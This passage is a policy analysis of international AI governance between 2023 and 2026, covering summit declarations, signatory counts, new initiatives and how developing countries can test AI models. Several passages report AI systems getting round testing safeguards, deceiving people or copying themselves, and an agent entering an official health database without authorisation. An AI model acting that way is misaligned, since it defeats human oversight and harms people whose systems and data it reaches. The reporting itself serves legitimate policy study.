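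According to a UN transcript, one speaker at the Global Dialogue argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure and which languages they test. Governments could then conclude that mistakes in an untested language are rare, even though nobody has looked for them.

Defenders of frontier safety reply that countries with weak defences may be the most exposed to misuse and accidents. At the Security Council, Bengio warned of a danger that "none can contain alone", and France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation reports that, on the same day, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. The case shows that a failure in a frontier system can affect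 a country that had no part in developing it.

It doesn't show that poor countries are more exposed than rich ones. A government with few security specialists would probably detect an attack later and recover more slowly, but it may also have fewer important systems online. The reply is stronger for biological risks, because an engineered disease would spread whether or not a country was connected to the internet, and a weak health system would make it deadlier.

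The two sides differ more on priorities than on methods. A team that can test a model for dangerous medical advice in Hausa has some of the skills needed to test whether the model will help someone make a weapon in that language. It is harder to decide what a ministry with ten specialists should have them do first. The ministry might reasonably start with the systems its hospitals and police already use, which would not mean it dismisses frontier risks.

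### Does low capacity predict a position?

Governments with little AI capacity seem more likely to ask for resources and a role in writing the rules, but low capacity does not reliably predict whether they want frontier AI restricted. Barbados and Nigeria both have little capacity, yet Barbados hosted a safety summit and Nigeria dismissed "paranoia". Argentina's resistance to regulation was closer to the American position than to that of Barbados, although the United States has vastly more compute than either country. In the same week, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for independent testing of frontier models before release, so support for stronger rules also came from rich countries.

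Politics and alliances may explain more. Milei opposes regulation in general and is an ally of US President Donald Trump, who has dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax". Pakistan, which wants decisions made at the UN, is also a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation. Either government's position could reflect dependence on a powerful partner, its own convictions, or both. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people and a growing technology industry, may also expect to gain more from rapid AI development than Barbados does.

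The speeches are weak evidence for any of these explanations. Jahangir and Hendrix chose eleven governments and quoted only a few lines from each, and the speeches aren't binding. Leaders of small states who speak at the UN also have reason to praise it as the place to make rules, because it gives them a vote. For a better test, researchers could classify all 128 statements that mentioned AI by what each government wanted restricted and what it wanted to receive. They could then check whether compute, income or alliances best predicted what governments wanted.

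## Did wider participation weaken the AI summits' safety commitments?

Governments held AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, the number of countries supporting the main declaration rose from 28 to 90, and its safety commitments became much vaguer. The additional countries may have helped weaken the commitments, but about half of them were outside the Global South, and the US government, which had taken part from the start, objected most openly to common rules.

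### What governments agreed at each summit

None of the four declarations is binding, so a weaker text here means one that names fewer dangers and promises fewer steps.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments at Bletchley Park warned clearly that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made softer promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write policies suited to their own circumstances, and support an international research network on frontier AI safety.

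A smaller group at Bletchley went further and agreed on state-led testing of new models before deployment, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies as participants. Singapore was the only participant from the Global South.

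The same ten countries and the European Union issued a leaders' declaration in Seoul (UK government, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), the most specific safety text of the series. They described capabilities that would make a model severely dangerous, such as helping non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which the risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

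The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. It promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, found no substantial safety commitments in the statement.

The table compares the most widely endorsed text from each summit. Its Global South column includes China, Singapore and the Gulf states but leaves out Türkiye, Armenia and Central Asia.

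| Summit | Endorsing countries | From the Global South | Refusals and absences | Most specific safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | 12 | No reported refusals; Russia absent | Support an international research network on frontier AI safety |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27, plus the EU | 11 | No reported refusals; China, Brazil and Ireland absent | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit |
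| Paris, February 2025 | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | About 18 | United States and United Kingdom refused | No concrete step |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 42 | No reported refusals; Nigeria and Türkiye absent | Recognise a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practice |

A missing signature is weaker evidence than a refusal to sign, since a government may have sent nobody or missed a deadline. Counts of the Paris signatories also vary slightly. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives 61 countries and regional blocs.

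Singh and colleagues counted 15 uses of the word "safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi. The count is a crude measure, because a text can repeat the word without committing anyone to anything, but the commitments also became vaguer after Seoul.

### How many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration?

Published totals for New Delhi range from 86 to 92, mostly because some countries joined later and some reports counted organisations. When the summit closed, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The figure of 88 therefore counts the same 86 countries plus the two organisations.

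Bangladesh then joined, bringing the total to 89 entries, the number on an early official list from the AI Impact Summit (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised it to 91 by 24 February, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The Indian foreign ministry's longer list, also from the AI Impact Summit (2026), has 92 entries, and Colombia is the only other addition. Two of the 92 are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, so 90 are countries. Singh and colleagues count these organisations twice when they give the total as 92 countries plus the two organisations.

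On the definition in the table, the Global South made up 47% of the India summit's signatories, only slightly more than the 43% at Bletchley. The summits brought in many more developing countries, but they brought in smaller European countries at about the same rate. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* gives the Global South a much higher share, 75%, but it also puts 35% of the signatories in the Global North, which adds up to 110%.

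### What New Delhi promised on safety and access

One of the New Delhi Declaration's seven themes is "secure and trusted AI". Under that heading, governments recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it does not mention weapons, loss of human control or any duty to test a model.

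The Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice, is the closest thing to a safety measure. Singh and colleagues report that the working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" to help countries in the Global South test and deploy AI, so some of the safety agenda seems to have survived under a different name.

The promises on access were hardly firmer, so if developing countries traded away safety for access, they got very little in return. Governments agreed that affordable AI resources would be critical to all countries and took note of a voluntary charter on spreading access, but they did not promise any chips, money or models. According to a South Centre policy brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called at the summit for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries, but the declaration doesn't mention the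 fund.

Companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems. *The Big Picture*, from the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next summit as the deadline. The developers also agreed to improve testing across languages and cultures, especially those of the Global South. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement clear, though non-binding, and the first of its kind.

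The promise to test in more languages could matter for safety, and wider participation may have added it, since the Seoul ministers had only noted the need for such testing. But a company could keep the promise by checking whether its chatbot gives useful farming advice in Marathi, without checking whether it gives dangerous advice. The voluntary commitments that sixteen companies signed in Seoul had addressed frontier safety directly.

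### Did the newcomers dilute the texts?

Jessica Galissaire, a policy researcher, told Euronews (2025) after the Paris summit that when so many countries draft a statement together, they look for "the smallest common denominator" and the result is often very weak.

The Indian hosts wanted a long list of endorsers for the declaration. The day before its release, Vaishnaw said there was already "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number", Common Dreams reported. More detailed agreements attracted fewer countries. Only 22 signed the charter on access, according to *India AI Summit* by the Indian think tank CPPR, while 90 endorsed the declaration, which took note of the charter. The small group that discussed testing at Bletchley also fits this pattern.

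However, a consensus text can only be as strong as its most reluctant endorser will accept, so adding a country weakens it only if that country wants a weaker text than all the others do. In New Delhi, the United States wanted a very weak text, and it is hard to name a developing country among the endorsers that had asked for a weaker one. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact.

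The United States endorsed the New Delhi text anyway. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points to the text's voluntary, non-binding language as a likely reason. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Both readings suggest that the hosts may have needed a weak text to keep the most powerful country's support, whatever the newcomers wanted.

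The timing also limits how much the newcomers could have influenced the text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from 10 February, nine days before the main meeting, which matches the final text except for small corrections and placeholders for the countries' names. Bangladesh, Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, so they almost certainly had no effect on the wording. But that draft was already a revision, and the drafters may have softened earlier versions to attract as many governments as possible.

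The Seoul summit is the clearest evidence against a simple link between wider participation and weaker commitments. The ministers' statement there used more specific language on severe risks than anything agreed at Bletchley, and almost the same number of countries took part. Eleven developing countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed to it. The Paris text was far weaker, and 31 more countries endorsed it than had endorsed the Seoul statement, but only about seven of those 31 were from the Global South.

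Wider participation could also have weakened the safety commitments without anyone objecting to them, because countries bring their own priorities and a two-page declaration can cover only a limited number. Singh and colleagues write that India moved beyond frontier AI and its risks to focus on practical uses and gather views from the Global South. This is probably the most convincing form of the dilution argument, at least for the New Delhi summit. But it depends more on who set the agenda than on how many countries signed, and France, as host of an earlier summit, had already moved the agenda in the same direction.

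### What else changed between 2023 and 2026

According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British security think tank RUSI, France treated its summit as the AI equivalent of the UN climate conferences. It invited more countries while moving attention away from safety. It also used the event to raise money, announcing more than €109 billion of investment.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for almost opposite reasons. According to CSIS, the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". EPC adds that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk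 and to a role for the United Nations.

We can't tell whether the American objections weakened the Paris text. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a draft from 30 January 2025 that already barely mentioned risks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* found the final statement identical to that draft, so the refusals at the summit did not change the text. French negotiators could have removed stronger language earlier to please the new American government, or they could have had little interest in such language themselves.

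Britain's stated reasons do not easily explain its choices at the summits. It said it declined the Paris statement partly because the text was too weak on security, but it then endorsed a New Delhi text with no concrete security duties. British policy had changed between the two summits. Days after Paris, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on innovation and national security. Neither government needed pressure from developing countries to make these changes.

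Companies also had new reasons to attend. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India had become Anthropic's second-largest market and that the company opened an office in Bengaluru. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years. When a government wants to attract developers and those developers want customers in its country, both have reason to avoid an argument about limits on AI.

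Four summits are too few to separate the effects of the number of countries, the host and the US position, since each could explain the pattern across all four. The number of countries hardly changed between Bletchley and Seoul, while the text became more specific. The number doubled between Seoul and Paris, but the host and its agenda also changed, and the United States had a new president. It rose again between Paris and New Delhi, when a developing country became host and the United States returned.

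A summit of 90 countries under a host committed to frontier safety would help separate the effect of wider participation from that of the host's priorities, as would a small summit under a host with other priorities. Negotiating records would probably help sooner. If earlier drafts of the New Delhi text contained the word "safety", the records might show which governments asked India to remove it, or whether India did so unprompted.

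### How researchers judged New Delhi

Researchers in India were fairly positive. In the Carnegie India collection, Nidhi Singh argues that the summit proved a developing country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad support for them. Tejas Bharadwaj credits India with balancing very different national approaches, and thinks the proposed commons kept India involved in safety even though the declaration didn't use the word. The South Centre also praised the summit for putting developing countries' concerns at the centre of the agenda.

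Research ICT Africa was more critical. It welcomed the wider support but called the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and regretted that middle powers had not formed a new coalition. Its researchers did not want to return to the Bletchley agenda, because they want safety work to cover harms already common in their regions, such as AI-enabled targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections.

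Kak called the outcome "another round of generic voluntary promises". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risks, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of these topics appeared in the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was milder and hoped the commitments would be a first step towards binding agreements.

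DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from an American research group, criticises the lack of enforceable safety standards but notes that earlier summits had not produced binding standards either. By that measure, the New Delhi summit gave up some shared language about risk and an unfinished plan for thresholds, but it did not abandon a working safety regime.

African researchers and frontier-safety campaigners therefore agree that the declaration was thin, but they want different things added to it. A proposal from Bharadwaj might serve both. He wants the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to discuss an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to testing tools they cannot afford alone.

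## Which AI safety initiatives did developing countries join in 2026?

About 30 developing countries joined a new AI organisation led by China in the summer of 2026. Far fewer signed the appeal for control of frontier AI that Finland and Norway launched that September. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan did both. These choices are probably better evidence of countries' priorities than their endorsements of the summit declarations, because the initiatives differed in what they asked for and offered in return.

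### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Supporting the UN's scientific panel on AI carried the least risk for governments because the panel cannot set rules or inspect anyone. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) explains that the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and to help improve capacity-building. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and chose the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. The panel's first report appeared in July.

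The General Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Most of the 117 votes must have come from outside the rich industrialised countries, even if all of those except the United States voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states cast no vote, but this doesn't show that they objected, because small delegations sometimes miss votes and countries too far behind on their dues can lose the right to vote.

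Danish, who works at the South Centre, wants the panel to estimate how much value companies extract from developing countries' data, assess access to frontier models, and identify who bears the costs of AI. A government could have voted for the panel in the hope of such findings, without supporting limits on frontier AI or having much interest in loss of control.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, required little more of governments than sending a delegation. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE. allAfrica reported that Guterres later said 111 of the 163 countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, which leaves only 52 with earlier experience. Fifty-two is too low if endorsing the New Delhi Declaration counts as taking part. Ninety countries endorsed it, and only about 30 UN members missed the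 Geneva meeting, so at least 60 or so endorsers must have attended. Guterres probably had a narrower set of forums in mind, though the Dialogue clearly brought in many newcomers.

The co-chairs' summary recorded calls to go beyond access to AI and build countries' capacity to develop, shape and govern it, but it contained no commitments. It also described the UN as "a distinctive convening platform", according to UN ODET, the UN's technology office. The Dialogue probably appealed to small states mainly because every UN member could attend, whereas the host of a summit chooses whom to invite. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

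### China's cooperation organisation

Joining the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a more formal commitment, because members sign a founding agreement and belong to a permanent body. Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Global Dialogue opened, and eight more joined soon afterwards.

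SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 countries that joined WAICO. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, places 16 of them in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. No European Union member joined, nor did the United States or India.

The founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization's work is mostly about development. Its three priorities, according to SESEC, are building capacity through training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role. None of these requires members to test or restrict frontier models.

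WAICO offers much of what developing countries requested at the Global Dialogue and asks little of its members on safety. Its members include Mozambique, Sudan and Togo, among the world's poorest countries. Membership suggests that a government wants help and will accept it from China, but it is almost no evidence of how that government views frontier risks.

The help could still affect safety rules later. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. A country that trained its inspectors in Shanghai and bought its systems from Chinese suppliers would have practical reasons to adopt them, even if the agreement didn't require it.

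### The Call for Control

The Finnish-Norwegian appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is much more directly about safety. It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

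The last request revives an idea that largely disappeared from summit texts after Seoul. But the wording is weaker than it first appears, because governments would only "explore" an institution, and the request for "mandatory" testing is addressed to companies without specifying who would require it.

The Call also promises stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". It says that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Many developing countries requested similar things in New York that week, and the drafters may have included this language to attract them. The Call doesn't mention money, and no signatory promised any specific country a laboratory or a team of testers.

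When Finland and Norway published the Call on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it, including two Finns and the president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that 21 countries and the Commission had signed by the next day. By 20 November, the total was 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which doesn't list the new signatories.

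Five of the 20 countries that joined the frontier safety appeal at launch were in the Global South, on the definition used earlier for the summits: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. That is 25%, compared with 47% for the New Delhi Declaration. Including Kazakhstan and Türkiye, which that definition leaves out, would raise the number to seven. Three of the five are rich, and none of the 20 countries was in the World Bank's low-income group. So some developing countries joined at launch, but those with the least capacity did not.

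The countries that signed may have wanted protection from risks created elsewhere. Mandatory testing would place little burden on Kenya, for example, though incident reporting would require more work from it. But if wanting protection were the only reason to sign, many more low-capacity countries should have done so.

### The Paris Call

France gathered a smaller group for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). All of these governments except France had signed the Call for Control at its launch.

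The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and benchmarks. Governments that cannot afford to develop their own methods could benefit from the repository whether or not they signed.

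The declaration was weaker on enforcement. Signatories committed to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". For an American company, those are presumably the American authorities, so the promise could be demanding in one country and nearly empty in another. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration set no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought it was too weak.

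The French presidency's English version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian government's version leaves that word out. The two governments may have posted different drafts, but verification is one of the harder things to agree on, because it could involve outsiders checking what a developer does.

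Of the first six governments to sign the Call, only Bahrain was from the Global South, and it is a rich Gulf state. Global Issues reports that 17 states had signed by 20 November, and allAfrica reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government three days later. Neither report lists them. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, although several leading American developers back the Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

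### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados planned their special summit on 23 November to start a discussion, not to negotiate an outcome. According to Global Issues, the UN expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Attendance is weaker evidence of support than a signature, but the plan would bring officials or experts from both leading AI powers into a discussion that a small developing country had helped convene. Leaving military uses off the agenda probably made this easier.

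The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that it urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of shared AI chips. Mottley said that, along with these requests for capacity, participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

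Mottley also wanted governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to allAfrica. A government could write such a condition into its own contracts without waiting for a treaty. But Barbados is a tiny market, and a large developer could refuse to sell there and lose little revenue. Macron suggested in a video message that companies should likewise have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. If many countries imposed the same condition, developers would lose much more by refusing.

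Guterres gave governments one year to develop a framework for managing AI risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he called for a globally inclusive framework and linked international oversight to human control of AI. The proposal includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the measures.

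Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework more modestly as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety infrastructure. A voluntary framework is easier to accept for a government like India's, which defends national control over AI. But it also raises doubts about the independent oversight, because developers in California or Hangzhou would not have to open their models to inspectors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

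### Who joined what

The table shows a dozen countries chosen to cover the main combinations. It counts only the launch signatories of the Call for Control and the first six governments in the Paris Call, so some countries marked "no" may have joined since. The table omits Bridgetown because attending it did not mean endorsing a negotiated text.

| Country | WAICO | Call for Control, at launch | Paris Call, first signatories |
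|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Founder | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Founder | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Founder | Yes | No |
| Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Founder | No | No |
| Pakistan | Founder | No | No |
| India | No | No | No |
| Barbados | No | No | No |
| China | Founder | No | No |
| United States | No | No | No |

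A missing signature can be misleading. Barbados has the same entries in the table as the United States, even though it hosted a safety summit and called for common rules. Pakistan asked the Security Council to limit the speed of AI development but was not among the Call's first signatories. It may have disliked the text, seen it too late, or preferred to pursue the matter only through the UN.

### Hedging or compatible memberships?

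Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan could have joined both WAICO and the Call for Control as a hedge. Kazakhstan is perhaps the most natural candidate, because it borders both China and Russia and has good reasons to want partners further away.

Joining both WAICO and the Call is not necessarily hedging, because the two groups are not obviously rivals. WAICO offers training and technology, while the Call asks for testing and incident reports. A government that wanted both capacity and protection would join both even if China and the West were on good terms. Both groups also assign a role to the UN, and neither text asks members to stay out of the other group. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony and later co-hosted the Bridgetown summit, where ministers from the Call's two founding countries were due to speak with Chinese experts.

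The hedging explanation is even weaker because the United States did not sign the appeal and opposes the kind of international institution the appeal calls for. A government trying to balance the United States against China would therefore gain little by signing. At most, the three countries were balancing China against Europe and its partners.

There is also no sign that joining one initiative discouraged countries from joining the other. WAICO has 37 members, and the Call had 20 countries at launch. If joining one had nothing to do with joining the other, about four countries would be in both, and three are. None of the Call's European signatories joined WAICO, nor did Canada or Australia. Of the Call's seven other signatories (Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates), three joined. Seven countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but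 a sharp split into two camps should have produced less overlap.

Compatibility is therefore the simpler explanation, and probably the better one for now. Hedging would be a more convincing explanation for a country that joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, because those two compete more directly over technology and suppliers. It would also be more plausible if China or a Western government demanded that its partners choose between memberships. Kenya's choice would then show which membership it valued more.

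The memberships count against a simple version of the claim that unequal capacity keeps developing countries out of safety cooperation. Some of them joined a frontier safety appeal within days, and Barbados convened its own summit. For rules on developing frontier models, the absences of the United States and China matter most. The United States stayed out of every initiative in the table and voted against the scientific panel's members. China set up an organisation focused on access and development but was not among the first signatories of either appeal on frontier models.

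### What signatures leave open

The signatures don't show whether anyone is carrying out the promises. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after its launch, so its member governments had little to implement. The Call for Control sets no deadline for its requests. The Paris Call's promise to publish test findings will be easier to check, although a government with no testing programme would have nothing to publish.

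Incident reporting may be the clearest example of a promise that many governments were willing but unable to keep. Global Issues reported that Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. There are more than 20 low-income countries, so most of them probably have none.

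## Can countries without frontier AI test the models they use?

Countries without frontier AI can test a good deal themselves, including whether a chatbot gives safe answers in their own languages and whether a government algorithm treats people fairly. A small team can run either test with little compute. Very few governments can test whether a new frontier model would help someone build a weapon or would deceive the people overseeing it. Other countries will mostly have to rely on those few.

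### What each step requires

An evaluation starts with choosing which risk to test for. This choice takes people who know how others will use the system and what could go wrong, and a foreign institute can't easily supply them. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternal health, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss an emergency. A tester in London would be unlikely to think of that. Foreign experts can still offer methods. France's evaluation institute advises testers with few resources to start from the decision their results will inform, and to try a light test before a deeper one, according to *International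 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

The tester then needs access to the model. Testers can download an open-weight model. For a closed model, they can usually pay to use the developer's online service, but they see only the inputs and outputs. They need the developer's permission to examine the model's internal workings or test an unreleased version. Free-credit programmes also give testers access, but on the provider's terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that none of the programmes those projects used offered long-term access that renewed automatically. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations,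 but this doesn't guarantee access for any particular evaluator, such as a ministry in Nairobi.

Writing the test questions, or prompts, takes people who know both the language and the subject. Many test sets are public and easy to borrow, but translation can spoil them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Canada's institute, which translated prompts into Cantonese. Some prompts meant to get a model to violate copyright made no sense under Canadian law, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016.

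Running the tests takes compute and engineers, and is probably the easiest step to hand to someone else. Singapore's institute ran Vij and colleagues' tests in all ten languages on its own platform, whose software is open source. The compute needed can be small. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of high-end chip time for a study of speech recognition. But a country that borrows a platform may be unable to repeat the test when the developer changes the model. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud and phishing tasks for a joint test of AI agents in 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any joint test. They found no such record for Canada's institute either, so national income doesn't fully explain the gap. Both institutes may have chosen to concentrate on languages.

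Someone must then grade the answers, ideally a native speaker who knows the subject. A government can hire graders from a neighbouring country that shares the language, or use another AI model. AI graders are cheap but unreliable. In Vij and colleagues' tests, AI and human grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The AI grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Swahili, it failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Human graders were also inconsistent, and some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

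Interpreting the results takes statistical skill, which a government can hire from abroad, and knowledge of the language. If a model gives no harmful help with a dangerous request in Yoruba only because its Yoruba is poor, it may give that help once its Yoruba improves.

Finally, a government needs the authority to act on the test results, and nobody else can give it that authority. A health ministry can delay a chatbot it is buying, but it has much less power over a foreign app already on people's phones.

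### Who belongs to the testing network?

The main group for joint government testing began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

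The network's new name leaves out "safety", and its recent work has been mostly about measurement. In July 2026, members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. They plan to turn to AI agents next. Adan and colleagues found three published joint tests, the last from July 2025, so the network seems to have put more effort into guidance than joint testing since then.

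The network's members don't all want the same things. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. A government that depends on American test results might reasonably want a second opinion.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the institutes' average budget at $10 million and their staffs at a few dozen people. It doesn't break the figures down by country, so the average could hide large differences. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own compute.

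Galdon Clavell and Magaard also count eleven members, with only Kenya and Singapore from the Global South. AISI lists ten members, but the count of two is right if Singapore belongs to the Global South. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, calls Kenya the only member from the Global South. Singapore is rich and led or co-led all three joint tests, so Kenya is the only member whose position is even roughly similar to that of most developing countries.

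India's institute isn't a member of the network, so the network tested AI agents in Hindi and Telugu without it. Brazil isn't a member either. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than 0.5% of that is for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million, or roughly two years of an average institute's budget.

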